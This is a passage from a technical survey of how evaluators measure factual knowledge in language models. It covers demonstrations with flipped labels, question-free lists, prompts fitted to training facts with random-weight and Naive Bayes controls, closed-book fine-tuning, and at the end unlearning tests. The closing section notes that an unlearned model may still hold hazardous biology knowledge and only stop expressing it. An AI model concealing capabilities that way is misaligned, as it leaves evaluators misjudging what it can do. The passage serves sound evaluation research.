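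Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disputed the claim that labels hardly matter. They measured both accuracy and the probability a model gave to the right label, using as many demonstrations as would fit in the prompt. For LLaMA-2-70B, random labels gave worse results than correct ones on all nine tasks. On short film reviews, the average log likelihood of the right label fell by 0.51. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right label fell by about 40%. On a paraphrase task, the log likelihood fell by only 0.04, which lowers the probability by about 4%. Kossen and colleagues think Min and colleagues missed the effect partly because they tested few large models, used only sixteen demonstrations, and relied on accuracy, which can stay the same while a model's confidence drops.

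They also built a task that could not have been in any model's training data. Two of the researchers took private messages they had sent each other and tested whether models could identify who wrote each one. Nearly every model did better than chance, so the models must have learned something from the demonstrations about how the two people write.

When the labels were flipped, the models learned to call good reviews negative more often than chance, but they remained less certain than with normal labels, and adding more examples eventually stopped narrowing the gap. Arbitrary labels were easier to learn than flipped ones and harder than correct ones. What is already in a model's weights therefore affects how quickly it learns a rule from the prompt.

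These results apply only partly to factual questions. A review and its label are an example of a general rule, but knowing when the *Titanic* sank doesn't help a model work out when the WHO was founded. Kossen and colleagues suggest that labels may matter less in question answering for this reason. Correct demonstrations about unrelated facts help mostly by showing the format and range of answers, which random labels also show.

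### What later work has confirmed or revised

The models in those experiments are old, and work from 2025 and 2026 supports some of the conclusions better than others. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters with up to eight demonstrations. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, correct demonstrations raised average accuracy over eight tasks from 69.5% to 79.3%, and demonstrations with flipped labels lowered it to 52.8%.

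Krishna Kumar concludes that small models can't override the usual meaning of a label, citing a "semantic override rate" of zero. That rate is zero by definition, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and no answer can match both.

On short film reviews, eight examples with flipped labels lowered Llama's accuracy from 90.4% to 47.4%, and the other 52.6% of its answers followed the flipped rule. That is a large effect for eight examples, but it falls well short of learning the new rule. When the model had to say whether two Quora questions meant the same thing, accuracy rose from 40.6% with no examples to 71.6% with flipped ones. The wrong examples evidently gave the model information about the task that the instruction hadn't, much as Min and colleagues had found.

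Results at small scale don't all agree. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model tested learned flipped labels to some extent, including models with quite different architectures and little more than a billion parameters. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) supports Kossen and colleagues. It used a task that asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. When "yes" and "no" were swapped, prompting alone did very poorly and fine-tuning did significantly better. This suggests that fine-tuning is better at replacing what a model had learned, and is therefore the riskier way to prepare a model for a test of its knowledge.

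The distinction between recognising a task and learning it also has some support from research on models' internal workings. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes the two to separate sets of attention heads (the components that move information between tokens), and uses flipped labels to check that the sets work independently.

Flipped labels can also test what a model already knows. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) tests whether a model can tell if researchers have set some of its internal activations to zero (dropout) or added random noise to them. The researchers use examples to teach the model to name these disturbances, once with the correct names and once with the names swapped. The examples are equally informative either way, so if the model does better with the correct names,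 it must have favoured them before seeing the examples. The researchers also use arbitrary names, such as X and Y, as a control.

Qwen models, which beat chance without examples, leaned towards the correct names. Gemma4-31B leaned the same way, but much more weakly. The researchers suggest that the examples may have exposed a preference too weak to show up without them. An evaluator could try this with facts with only two possible answers, such as which of two rivers is longer.

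### Abilities that disappear without demonstrations

If demonstrations can teach a model a task, some abilities that researchers attribute to large models might come from the prompt. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They and others had often tested for such abilities with demonstrations in the prompt. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked which abilities would remain without demonstrations.

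In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) describe how Lu and colleagues tested models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families on 22 tasks. Lu and colleagues examined the effects of demonstrations, instruction tuning and written reasoning separately. When asked zero-shot, without demonstrations, the models did only slightly better than guessing on 20 of the tasks. The exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, which mostly tests memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests formal knowledge of language. Lu and colleagues concluded that the emergent abilities depended on in-context learning, and that instruction tuning improved scores without producing real reasoning.

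Berti and colleagues object that newer models have made these findings out of date. They cite Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 96.4% on school mathematics problems and o3's 87.7% on doctoral-level science questions, and models have improved a great deal since then. High scores from current models make it hard to maintain that instruction-tuned models can't reason. These scores are weaker evidence about base models, because Claude and o3 have had a lot of further training.

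A base model may also score near chance zero-shot because it doesn't treat the prompt as a question to answer. Demonstrations could then improve its score just by making the task clear. So even if a model needs demonstrations to do well, they could be either eliciting the ability or teaching it. The Hindu Knowledge result is encouraging for tests of stored facts because it suggests that models can show factual knowledge without demonstrations even when they fail at much else.

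### Asking with examples and no question

An evaluator can also keep the demonstrations and remove the question. Wu, Khan and colleagues (2024) do this in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*. They list many subject-answer pairs of the same kind, then add the subject they want to test. To check whether a model knows when Einstein was born, they might write "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein" and see whether it continues with 1879. The model has to infer from the pairs that the numbers are years of birth.

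This removes any hints in the wording. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which "x is elected y" worked better than "x has the position of y". The word "elected" rules out answers such as "professor", so some of the improvement may have come from the hint.

One of their examples shows how the pairs replace the question. Given one pair, "Albert Einstein 1879", followed by the name of the physicist Peter Grünberg, Llama2-7B continued with 2007, the year Grünberg won a Nobel Prize, instead of 1939, the year he was born. With four correct pairs, it answered 1939. When the years in the pairs were wrong, it answered 2007 again.

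When an ordinary prompt included the words "was born in", the model answered 1939 even if the years in the examples were wrong. Those examples only had to show the format, whereas the examples in the question-free prompt also had to show what was being asked. Wu and colleagues connect this difference with Pan and colleagues' distinction between recognising a task and learning it. With many pairs, Wu and colleagues' method was fairly robust to examples the model didn't know but remained sensitive to wrong ones.

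On four open models, the method extracted an average of 61% of the facts, compared with 45% for prompts written by people and 32% for prompts mined from text. Part of this advantage came from getting the format right. When the models only had to rank the correct answer above 99 others, the scores were 78%, 71% and 50% respectively. The method also makes models easy to compare because the same list works for all of them. Wu and colleagues used it on 49 models and 20,000 facts, and found that instruction tuning reduced the number of facts the method extracted.

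The prompt can still contain hints, although the paper says its design eliminates that risk. A long list of correct pairs shows which answers are common, and some answers are much more common than others. One of the largest improvements was for the position an athlete plays, from 17% with human-written prompts to 43% with the list of pairs, even when the model only had to rank the options. The pairs may have made the question clearer, but they also show the model which positions come up most often. Adding invented athletes at the end of the same list would help distinguish these explanations.

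### Offering the model an answer

An evaluator can also put a candidate answer in the prompt and see how the model responds. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, used this to separate two reasons why a model may be unsure of the next word. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", there is only one natural answer, so an unsure model lacks a fact. After "Vänern is", many continuations would fit, so a model can be unsure however much it knows.

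One test tries the model's own most likely next tokens one at a time. Each input contains the prompt followed by one candidate, a marker that separates documents, and then the prompt again. If the model lacks the fact, it should adopt the candidate and become much more confident. If many continuations are possible, seeing one of them shouldn't change its confidence much. The score is the lowest entropy, or uncertainty, that the model reaches with any of the candidates.

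Ahdritz and colleagues checked the score by using it to predict whether a larger model would be confident about the same token. They looked at tokens where the smaller model had two to four bits of uncertainty, equivalent to choosing among 4 to 16 equally likely options. For LLaMA models, the score had an AUC of 0.61 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the smaller model's original uncertainty. In one comparison, leaving out the marker lowered the AUC from 0.68 to 0.56. On Pythia, another family of open models, the score did no better than the original uncertainty. A model's tendency to copy therefore contains some information about whether it lacks an answer, but not enough to judge individual facts.

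Models also copy from the prompt when they do have an answer. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, first asked models to complete sentences about people, places and products. They treated each model's answers, right or wrong, as its stored knowledge. They then put a contradictory statement in front of the sentence, such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan", using an answer that the model had given a very low probability. All four models, which had between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters, mostly repeated the false statement.

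A conflict test, in which the prompt contradicts the model's own answer, can support a claim that a model holds a fact much better than a claim that it doesn't. If a model keeps its answer despite the prompt, that is good evidence that the answer is in its weights. But the models that followed the prompt had just given a different answer, so following it didn't mean they lacked one.

Tighidet and colleagues also trained classifiers on the models' activations to detect whether an answer would come from the prompt or from stored knowledge. The best result was 87%, for Pythia-1.4B, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifiers did no better than chance on the first token of the prompt, as expected, because the contradiction had not yet appeared.

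Before running these experiments, Tighidet and colleagues removed facts whose answers looked like their subjects, such as Croatia and Croatian, or Princeton University Press and Princeton. A model could complete those without having stored anything about them. Evaluators could easily apply this filter in any test of factual knowledge, though it won't catch less direct hints in names.

### How a long passage can reveal a stored fact

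A passage about the subject is a much stronger prompt than a few demonstrations. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* relies on such passages to separate facts that a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. It uses 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For each one, the researchers show the model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words. In one task the model has to continue the text, and in the other a direct question replaces the last sentence. They sample eight responses to each and grade the task as

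$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

where $c_q$ is the number of correct responses and $i_q$ the number of incorrect ones. If the grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks, they count the fact as encoded, meaning stored in the weights. To count as known, a fact has to pass four questions without the passage. Two ask for the answer given the subject, and two ask for the subject given the answer.

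The passage can help the model guess a fact as well as find one it has stored. A passage on the WHO might mention that governments signed its constitution in 1946 and that it came into force "on 7 April" of some later year. A model that had never stored the year could narrow it down to two or three, and would pass if it guessed 1948. The researchers tried to prevent this by having Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model, select answers that were hard to guess and didn't appear in the passage. They also turned off reasoning so that the tested model couldn't work out the answer in writing.

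Gemma3-1B, the smallest model tested, failed to encode about 85% of the facts, which suggests that a weak model could guess the answer from the passages at most about 15% of the time. A larger model knows more about the surrounding history and would guess better, so it is still unclear what share of the facts GPT-5 could guess.

The same models that encoded 95–98% of the facts failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. Some of this gap comes from the definitions rather than from failures of recall, because a fact needs to pass only one of two tasks to count as encoded but all four questions to count as known. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing any task or question, with or without the passage, and that the results were independent. It would then count as encoding 99% of facts but knowing only 66%. Results for the same fact are surely not independent, so this example exaggerates the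 effect.

This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two directions, since both have to meet the same standard. GPT-5 could give the answer from the subject for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and the subject from the answer for 74%. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. The models could recognise the connection in both directions, even when they could produce the answer in only one.

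### Reasoning as context the model writes for itself

A model that reasons before answering writes its own passage. Before answering 1948, it might recall that the WHO belongs to the United Nations, that its constitution dates from 1946, and that ratification took a couple of years. Each sentence makes the next easier to produce, much as an evaluator's prompt would. But unless the model can use a search engine or other tools, the information in these sentences comes from its weights and the question.

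Written reasoning can let a model derive an answer it never stored, although it can't leak an outside fact the way a careless demonstration can. The model in the example could have worked out "1947 or 1948" from the date of the constitution and then guessed. A test of whether a model can give a dangerous answer should count derived answers, but a test of whether a developer has removed a particular fact must distinguish recalling that fact from deriving it from others.

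*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* concludes that reasoning mostly helps with recall. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. The researchers argue that encoding should have mattered less if the models had mainly been guessing or deducing, and that questions about a single fact shouldn't need much deduction anyway. Reasoning also made the answers more consistent, which counts against the explanation that it helps by producing more varied answers, one of which is more likely to be correct.

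The facts that a model hasn't encoded serve as an imperfect control group. They are probably more obscure, so the model also has fewer related facts to reason from, and the researchers acknowledge that deduction would explain some of the difference. Still, the 5–20% rate gives a rough idea of how often reasoning produces an answer that the passages couldn't elicit. Some of those answers may be stored facts that both encoding tasks failed to detect.

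Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini-3-Pro, it raised recall of facts from the least-read fifth of Wikipedia pages by 20.1 points, compared with 11.3 points for the most-read fifth. An evaluator who turns reasoning off will therefore underestimate a model's knowledge most on obscure subjects. The simplest precaution is to run the test with and without reasoning and report both scores.

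### Controls to run on a prompt

Whatever the prompt, an evaluator can find out much of what it contributes by changing one part at a time.

An evaluator can shuffle the answers among the demonstrations, so that the Eiffel Tower gets 1912 and the *Titanic* 1889. This makes the pairings wrong but keeps the format and the range of answers the same. If the score doesn't change, the model didn't need correct pairings. If the score falls, the reason is less clear, because Kossen and colleagues point out that a capable model may recognize that the answers are wrong and give wrong answers too. Shuffling also can't detect the most likely leak. If the demonstrations are UNESCO and UNICEF, swapping 1945 and 1946 still hints that the WHO was founded at around the same time.

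To detect that leak, she can take the demonstrations from another relation with the same format. For the WHO question, she might use novelists' birth years. The prompt still shows short questions followed by four digits, but gives no information about when organisations began. If the question is clearly worded and the score still falls, the original demonstrations were probably helping the model guess. This control doesn't work for question-free lists, because only the pairs identify the relation being tested, so they have to come from it.

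Invented entities measure guessing more directly. Next to the question about the WHO, the evaluator asks when the World Sleep Hygiene Organization was founded, using the same prompt, and marks the reply as if the right answer were 1948. She does this for every question, giving each invented name the same hints about country, period and type as the real one. The share of these replies that match gives a guessing rate $g$. If the model gets a share $a$ of the real questions right, and if it guesses at the same rate whenever it doesn't hold a fact, the share it holds is

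$$k = \frac{a - g}{1 - g}$$

If the model answers 60% of the real questions and 20% of the invented ones correctly, $k$ is 50%. Modern chat models may reply that they have never heard of the organisation, which would make $g$ too low. The evaluator can then tell the model to guess in both versions, or compare the probabilities it assigns to 1948 and 1949. The estimate of $k$ will still be too high if the real names contain hints that the invented ones lack.

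Finally, she should ask each question in several wordings and put the demonstrations in several orders. Kossen and colleagues found that models give more weight to examples near the end of the prompt, so order matters. Wording may matter less than it did for BERT. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports no significant differences in 104 comparisons between questions close to Wikipedia's phrasing and more natural ones. Reversing the question to ask for the subject made more difference, so she should include some reversed questions. She should choose the wordings before seeing any scores, and report the average and the spread. Keeping only the highest-scoring wording would be a small form of training, because the scores would determine the prompt.

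## Prompts fitted to training facts, and the controls that expose them

A fitted prompt is one whose words or vectors are chosen to maximise accuracy on a set of training facts. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers went from choosing prompts by their scores to training them, until the prompt had become a small trained model attached to a large frozen one. The training facts were always different from the test facts, so it seemed safe to count any gain in test accuracy as knowledge that earlier prompts had missed.

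### From a hand-written sentence to trained vectors

Each fact in the LAMA benchmark has a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, place of birth, Florence). The part used below covers 41 relations from the database Wikidata, with up to 1,000 facts for each, and every answer is a single token. Petroni and colleagues counted a fact as known if the model correctly filled the blank in the relation's hand-written sentence. They supplied no training facts because they wanted to test models as they were. The smaller BERT model scored 31.1%, averaged over the relations.

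Jiang and colleagues collected a separate training set of about 950 Wikidata facts per relation and used it to choose better prompts. They took some prompts from Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a training fact, and made others by translating an existing prompt into German and back. For religion, "who converted to" scored 60 points higher than the hand-written "is affiliated with the … religion". The best single prompts in their collection, LPAQA, raised BERT's average to 34.1%.

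In *AUTOPROMPT*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used a program to write the prompt. The program puts five tokens between the subject and the blank and replaces them one at a time. At each step it uses the model's gradients to estimate which tokens would most increase the probability of the right answers to the training facts, tries those candidates, and keeps the best. The resulting prompts are rarely grammatical English. The prompt for musical genre is "freaking genre orchestra fiction acid", placed after the musician's name. AutoPrompt reached 42.2%, and Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier work had estimated.

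Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, dropped the requirement that a prompt consist of tokens at all. BERT turns every token into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, before processing it. Their method, OptiPrompt, inserts new lists of numbers at that point and trains them directly. For a relation with $n$ training facts, each with a subject $s_i$ and an object $o_i$, it looks for the vectors $V$ that minimise

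$$L(V) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(o_i \mid s_i, V)$$

where $p(o_i \mid s_i, V)$ is the probability BERT assigns to the right answer when it reads the subject, the trained vectors and the blank. The loss is low when BERT gives the right answers high probabilities. Training changes only the vectors, and BERT's own weights stay fixed. Five vectors contain 3,840 numbers, fitted on 800 facts for each relation. The best version takes the number and position of its vectors from the hand-written prompt, and starts them at the embeddings of that prompt's words. It scored 48.6%.

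These methods differ greatly in how much information from the training facts a prompt can hold. Choosing one of forty ready-made paraphrases can convey at most about five bits, and choosing five tokens from BERT's vocabulary of about 29,000 can convey about 74. OptiPrompt's 3,840 trained numbers can hold far more. Shin and colleagues had recommended prompts over probes because a probe has extra parameters that can learn the task by themselves, but OptiPrompt's vectors are also extra parameters.

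### Guessing the test facts without BERT

Zhong and colleagues asked whether their improvement meant that BERT stored more facts than previously thought. They first checked how well two simple programs could predict the test facts from the training facts alone, without using BERT.

A program that always gives the relation's most common answer in the training facts gets 17.3% of the test facts right. The 22.0% reported elsewhere for this strategy comes from using the most common answers in the test set instead. The strategy works well for some relations, such as continent, where 72% of the facts have the answer Antarctica.

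The other program is a Naive Bayes classifier, which also uses the words in the subject's name. It picks the object that maximises

$$P(o \mid r) \prod_i P(o \mid w_i)$$

where $P(o \mid r)$ is how common the object is for that relation and $P(o \mid w_i)$ measures how often it goes with the word $w_i$. This classifier gets 24.6% of the test facts right, though no test fact appears in its training data.

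In the "member of" relation, it apparently learns that anything with "football" in its name belongs to FIFA, so it gets the Ghana Football Association right. It scores 59.6% on this relation, compared with 2.2% for always giving the most common answer. For manufacturers, it learns to match names containing "Chevrolet" to Chevrolet and names containing "BMW" to BMW, so it correctly identifies the makers of the Chevrolet Impala and the BMW M Coupe, and it scores 62.0%.

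Keeping the training and test facts separate is not enough. A thousand birthplaces still show which cities are common in Wikidata and which first names go with them, even though one person's birthplace may reveal nothing about another's.

### Fitting prompts to a model that knows nothing

A pattern in the training facts matters only if a fitted prompt can exploit it. To test whether prompts can, Zhong and colleagues also fitted them on control models, much as other researchers had done with probes.

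The first control keeps BERT's architecture but sets all its weights to random numbers. This network hasn't been trained on any text, so it can't contain any facts. Prompts are then fitted to it on the usual training facts, and it is tested on LAMA. Any correct answers beyond chance must come from the training facts.

The second control randomises only the embeddings and keeps BERT's inner layers. BERT uses the same embeddings to read tokens and to predict them, so the model loses the learned link between "Florence" and what it had stored about Florence. Zhong and colleagues included this control because prompts are hard to optimise on a fully random network, so the first control could understate how much a prompt learns from the training facts.

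For the last control, they fine-tuned the randomised models on the training facts, changing all the weights. This gives a better estimate of how much anyone could predict from those facts. Averaging the published results for the 41 relations gives these scores on LAMA:

| Method | All weights random | Only embeddings random | Real BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 0% | 4% | 42.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 17% | 20% | 48.6% |
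| Full fine-tuning | 21% | 26% | — |

OptiPrompt gets a network with random weights to answer about one in six LAMA questions correctly. Nearly all of these correct answers are the most common answer for the relation. A random network's output still depends on its input, so training can find vectors that push the output towards "French" whoever the subject is. For the languages a person speaks, OptiPrompt also got the random network to answer "English" for some people and "French" for others, with a score of 25.3%.

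AutoPrompt's zero on the random-weight control is misleading. On the trained BERT, its prompts for six relations produce the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. The prompt for the position a person held, "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", makes BERT answer "bishop" for every person in the test. Shin and colleagues had tried to prevent this by barring proper nouns and any token that was an answer in the training data. But "consecrated" is neither, and BERT has learned to associate it with the sort of person who gets consecrated. A random network has no such associations for a prompt made of words to exploit, so the random-weight control can badly underestimate what the same method learns when applied to a trained model.

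Even the mild fitting in LPAQA had this effect. The hand-written prompt for positions was "has the position of", and the best LPAQA prompt added the word "a". BERT then answered "bishop" for 50.9% of the people instead of 9.5%, though the true share is 27.3%. Accuracy rose from 8.0% to 16.1%. Choosing among forty prompts conveys very little information, but it's enough to favour a wording that brings out a common answer.

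The controls also help in comparing models. On a slightly smaller test set, OptiPrompt scored 52.7% on the larger BERT and 50.8% on the smaller one. With random weights, the larger model did slightly worse than the smaller one, 19.3% to 19.9%, which suggests that its lead doesn't come from being better at learning from the training facts. Zhong and colleagues cautiously take this as a sign that the larger BERT stores one or two per cent more of the facts.

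### Easy facts and hard facts

Subtracting the control's score from the real one could undercount what BERT knows, because BERT may well know some of the facts the control guessed correctly, such as who makes the Porsche Cayenne. Zhong and colleagues instead divided the test facts into easy and hard ones. A fact is easy if any of three models trained only on the training facts gets it right: the Naive Bayes classifier, a BERT fine-tuned from random embeddings, or a BERT fine-tuned from entirely random weights. All other facts are hard.

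| Test facts | Number | Hand-written | LPAQA | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10,546 | 41.5% | 47.0% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
| Hard | 23,493 | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| All | 34,039 | 31.1% | 34.1% | 42.2% | 48.6% |

OptiPrompt raises accuracy over hand-written prompts by 8.7 points on the hard facts, from 24.3% to 33.0%, and by 34.1 points on the easy facts, from 41.5% to 75.6%. Allowing for the sizes of the two groups, roughly two-thirds of OptiPrompt's improvement and more than four-fifths of AutoPrompt's are on facts that a model could have guessed from the training data. AutoPrompt gained only 2.4 points on the hard facts, which is weak support for the claim that BERT had been underestimated.

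OptiPrompt's improvement on the hard facts is better evidence, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that OptiPrompt is better at both learning from training data and eliciting facts. The results for individual relations support both conclusions. The hand-written prompts for an athlete's position and a person's citizenship scored close to zero, while OptiPrompt scored above 40% on both.

| Relation | Hand-written | OptiPrompt | OptiPrompt, random weights | OptiPrompt, hard facts |
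|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position played | 0.5% | 44.0% | 41.7% | 4.3% |
| Citizenship | 0.0% | 47.1% | 10.0% | 39.0% |

For athletes, fitting mostly produced a prompt that makes BERT answer "midfielder". For citizenship, the hand-written prompt was at fault. "[Name] is [blank] citizen" calls for a word like "Danish", but the answer key lists countries, so BERT was bound to fail whatever it knew. Fitting the prompt corrected the type of answer. An evaluator who saw only the overall scores would have treated the two gains as the same.

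Fitting can also lower a score. LAMA has two relations about capitals, and their facts are almost impossible to guess from other facts (only three of the 935 are easy). On these relations, the hand-written prompts scored 68.0% and the best OptiPrompt version 60.7%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that few prompts elicit capitals well and that the optimisation has trouble finding those prompts. In the "member of" relation, OptiPrompt raised accuracy on easy facts from 87.1% to 95.0% but lowered it on the 86 hard ones from 34.9% to 14.0%. The fitted prompt probably relied on cues like "football" and overrode some of what BERT knew. Because a fitted prompt can both hide knowledge and supply it, its score is not a reliable lower or upper bound on what the model knows.

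### What the split leaves open

A hard fact may still be guessable, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge, because their three models needn't have found every pattern in the training facts. A bigger difficulty is that a guess can combine a pattern the prompt picked up from those facts with something the model already knew. For example, one of the hard facts is that Francis Hagerup, a Norwegian prime minister, worked in Oslo. BERT answered correctly with OptiPrompt, but answered Copenhagen with AutoPrompt and London with LPAQA. BERT may have known where Hagerup worked, but it could also have combined a pattern from the training facts, that people in this dataset tend to work in capitals, with a general association between names like his and Norway. A random model can't make that guess because it has learned nothing about names, and Naive Bayes can't unless "Hagerup" is in the training set. A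 stricter control would be a model that has learned ordinary language but was never trained on the tested facts.

The model may actually know some of the easy facts. BERT answered 94.7% of the easy manufacturer questions correctly with the hand-written prompts, which use no training facts. Some of these answers are surely guesses from names, since the question often contains the answer. Discarding the easy facts would still exclude some facts that the model knows, and would exclude more of them for a model that knows a lot.

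Zhong and colleagues say that their analysis can't show which strategy a model used for a particular answer. The model may have learned which answers are common, linked a word in the subject's name to an answer, drawn on its general knowledge of words, or stored the fact itself. They hoped that later methods would trace individual predictions to training examples. The split is therefore most useful for comparing prompts over many facts and shouldn't be used to certify that a model knows any one of them.

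### When the prompt gives the answer without the subject

A check that takes much less work is to remove the subject from the question. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, blanked out the name as well as the answer, so BERT had to complete a sentence saying that an unnamed person was born in an unnamed place. The resulting probabilities show which answers the prompt favours by itself. The closer they were to the distribution of right answers in LAMA, the better the prompt scored. This held for the averages of hand-written, LPAQA and AutoPrompt prompts.

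Some of the highest-scoring prompts are barely about the relation being tested. For the place where someone worked, "used to work in" scored 11.0% and "was born in" scored 40.3%. The second prompt is about birthplace, but its usual answers match LAMA's much better.

Cao and colleagues also built WIKI-UNI, a test that covers the same 41 relations but in which every answer to a relation appears equally often. With the hand-written prompts, the larger BERT scored 30.4% on LAMA and 16.5% on WIKI-UNI. On WIKI-UNI, its five most frequent answers to each relation still made up 52% of its replies, although the five most frequent correct answers covered less than 8% of the questions. So answer frequencies can inflate scores even when nobody has fitted the prompt.

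"Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?" concludes that BERT is mostly guessing, with some guidance from the subject, and that it isn't a reliable store of facts. This conclusion is stronger than the results support. BERT scored 16.5% on WIKI-UNI, where always giving the most common answer would score only 1.7%, so it was getting a lot from the subject, whether from stored facts or from clues in the name. Part of its drop in accuracy may also have come from rarer answers, which BERT would know less about.

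Jiang and colleagues had already published a correction of this kind alongside their main results. They computed accuracy separately for each distinct answer and then averaged, so that French counted no more than any other language. On this measure, always guessing the most common answer scored 2.2%, and the hand-written prompts and the best LPAQA prompts both scored 22.8%, so the gain from 31.1% to 34.1% disappeared. Weighted combinations of prompts still raised the score to 26.6%, so frequent answers don't explain all of LPAQA's improvement.

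Removing facts with revealing names doesn't stop a model from guessing correctly by giving common answers. On LAMA-UHN, a version of LAMA without those facts, BERT's score with hand-written prompts falls to 21.8%, but always giving the most common answer scores 23.8%.

### Controls in later evaluations

In their 2023 survey, Youssef and colleagues still considered it unclear whether optimised prompts improve scores by leaking new knowledge into the model. They ask evaluators to consider how the answers in a test are distributed. They also describe a proposal by Wang and colleagues to reduce the bias of optimised prompts towards certain answers by making all candidate answers equally probable when the subject is missing, and the right answer more probable when the subject is present.

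Some recent evaluators avoid the problem by doing very little fitting. For their 2025 study of hidden knowledge, Gekhman and colleagues revised their instructions only until the models reliably gave the right type of answer, such as a person for a question about marriage. After that, they saw no meaningful differences between versions. Stopping there is sensible because it corrects the kind of fault that ruined LAMA's citizenship prompt without rewarding prompts that favour common answers. Gekhman and colleagues accept that the models might have scored considerably better with a more carefully optimised instruction.

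Other work checks whether results depend on the prompt's wording. *Probing the Knowledge Boundary* (2026), which asks models to list everything they know about fields such as deep learning, replaced two phrases in its prompts with synonyms. The number of statements extracted rose by 6.3%, and the ranking of the prompting strategies stayed the same. This stability supports comparisons but doesn't rule out guessing, since two wordings may favour the same common answers.

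Comparing a model's answers with the true distribution remains useful for current models. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) did this for multiple-choice questions with options A to E. An earlier study's prompt had included a sample answer to show the format, and the models favoured the letter in that sample. The order in which the instruction listed the letters also seemed to affect their answers. Shortening the instruction and restricting the output to valid answers reduced the bias. Nobody had fitted that prompt to training facts, but it still biased the models toward certain answers regardless of the question.

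Prompts are still being fitted to training examples, now by programs that rewrite ordinary text to raise scores. *TextReg* (2026) treats overfitting by such programs as a problem to correct, though it tests reasoning rather than stored facts. An evaluator who uses one of these programs on facts is fitting a prompt, just as AutoPrompt does, and a random-weight control may again give a falsely reassuring score of zero. She would learn more by training a Naive Bayes classifier on the same facts and by testing the fitted prompt with a blank or invented subject. Neither check requires access to the model's weights, so she can use both when evaluating a commercial model.

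## Fine-tuning on some facts and testing on others

Fine-tuning can teach a model even more than a fitted prompt can, as Zhong and colleagues found with their random-weight models. But it also trains the model thoroughly to answer in the required form, and it can bring out knowledge that prompts miss. To get these benefits without teaching the answers, an evaluator has to train the model on facts that carry no information about the facts she tests.

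### Closed-book question answering

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, fine-tuned T5 to answer factual questions without any accompanying text. They called this closed-book question answering, after closed-book exams. Most earlier systems looked up answers in Wikipedia or received a passage that contained them. Since T5 saw only the question, Roberts and colleagues took its score as a measure of what it had stored.

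"How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?" used questions from web searches (Natural Questions and WebQuestions) and from quiz websites (TriviaQA). For each dataset, the model was trained on 90% of the training questions, the other 10% were used to choose the best saved version, and that version was run on the test questions. Larger models did better, with the score on Natural Questions rising from 25.9% at 220 million parameters to 32.6% at 11 billion. The automatic marking was harsh, since only 62% of 150 rejected answers were wrong.

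None of this shows how much the training questions contributed. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, compared the training and test questions of the same three datasets. No test question was an exact copy of a training question, but 28–34% were paraphrases of one with the same answer. For example, "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" is a test question, and "who does max voice in a goofy movie" is a training question. Between 58% and 72% of the test answers were also answers to training questions.

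Lewis and colleagues then scored several systems separately on each kind of question. The results for Natural Questions were:

| System | All questions | Paraphrase in training | New question, answer seen in training | Answer not seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 36.6% | 77.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
| BART | 26.5% | 67.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| Copying from the most similar training question | 26.7% | 69.4% | 7.0% | 0.0% |

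The last system stores no facts beyond the training questions, yet it matched BART, a smaller language model from Facebook. About 70% of the questions T5 answered correctly had a paraphrase in the training set. T5 may have known many of those answers before fine-tuning, and Lewis and colleagues point out that answers missing from the training set tend to be rarer. The fall from 77.2% to 9.4% therefore exaggerates how much fine-tuning taught T5. The scores can't separate these effects because nobody chose the training questions to be uninformative about the test.

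Closed-book tests are still in use. *NanoKnow* (2026) applies them to small models whose pretraining text is public and finds that the models answer more accurately when that text supports the answer.

### What it would mean for a fact to be gone

Deeb and Roger needed a stricter design because they were testing unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model and keep the rest. An unlearned model that answers questions about hazardous biology no better than chance may still have the knowledge and only have stopped expressing it.

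Deeb and Roger define removal by imagining a different world. Suppose the WHO had begun in 1949 and the training text said so. If unlearning really removes the date, the finished weights should give no clue as to which of the two worlds the model comes from. Formally,

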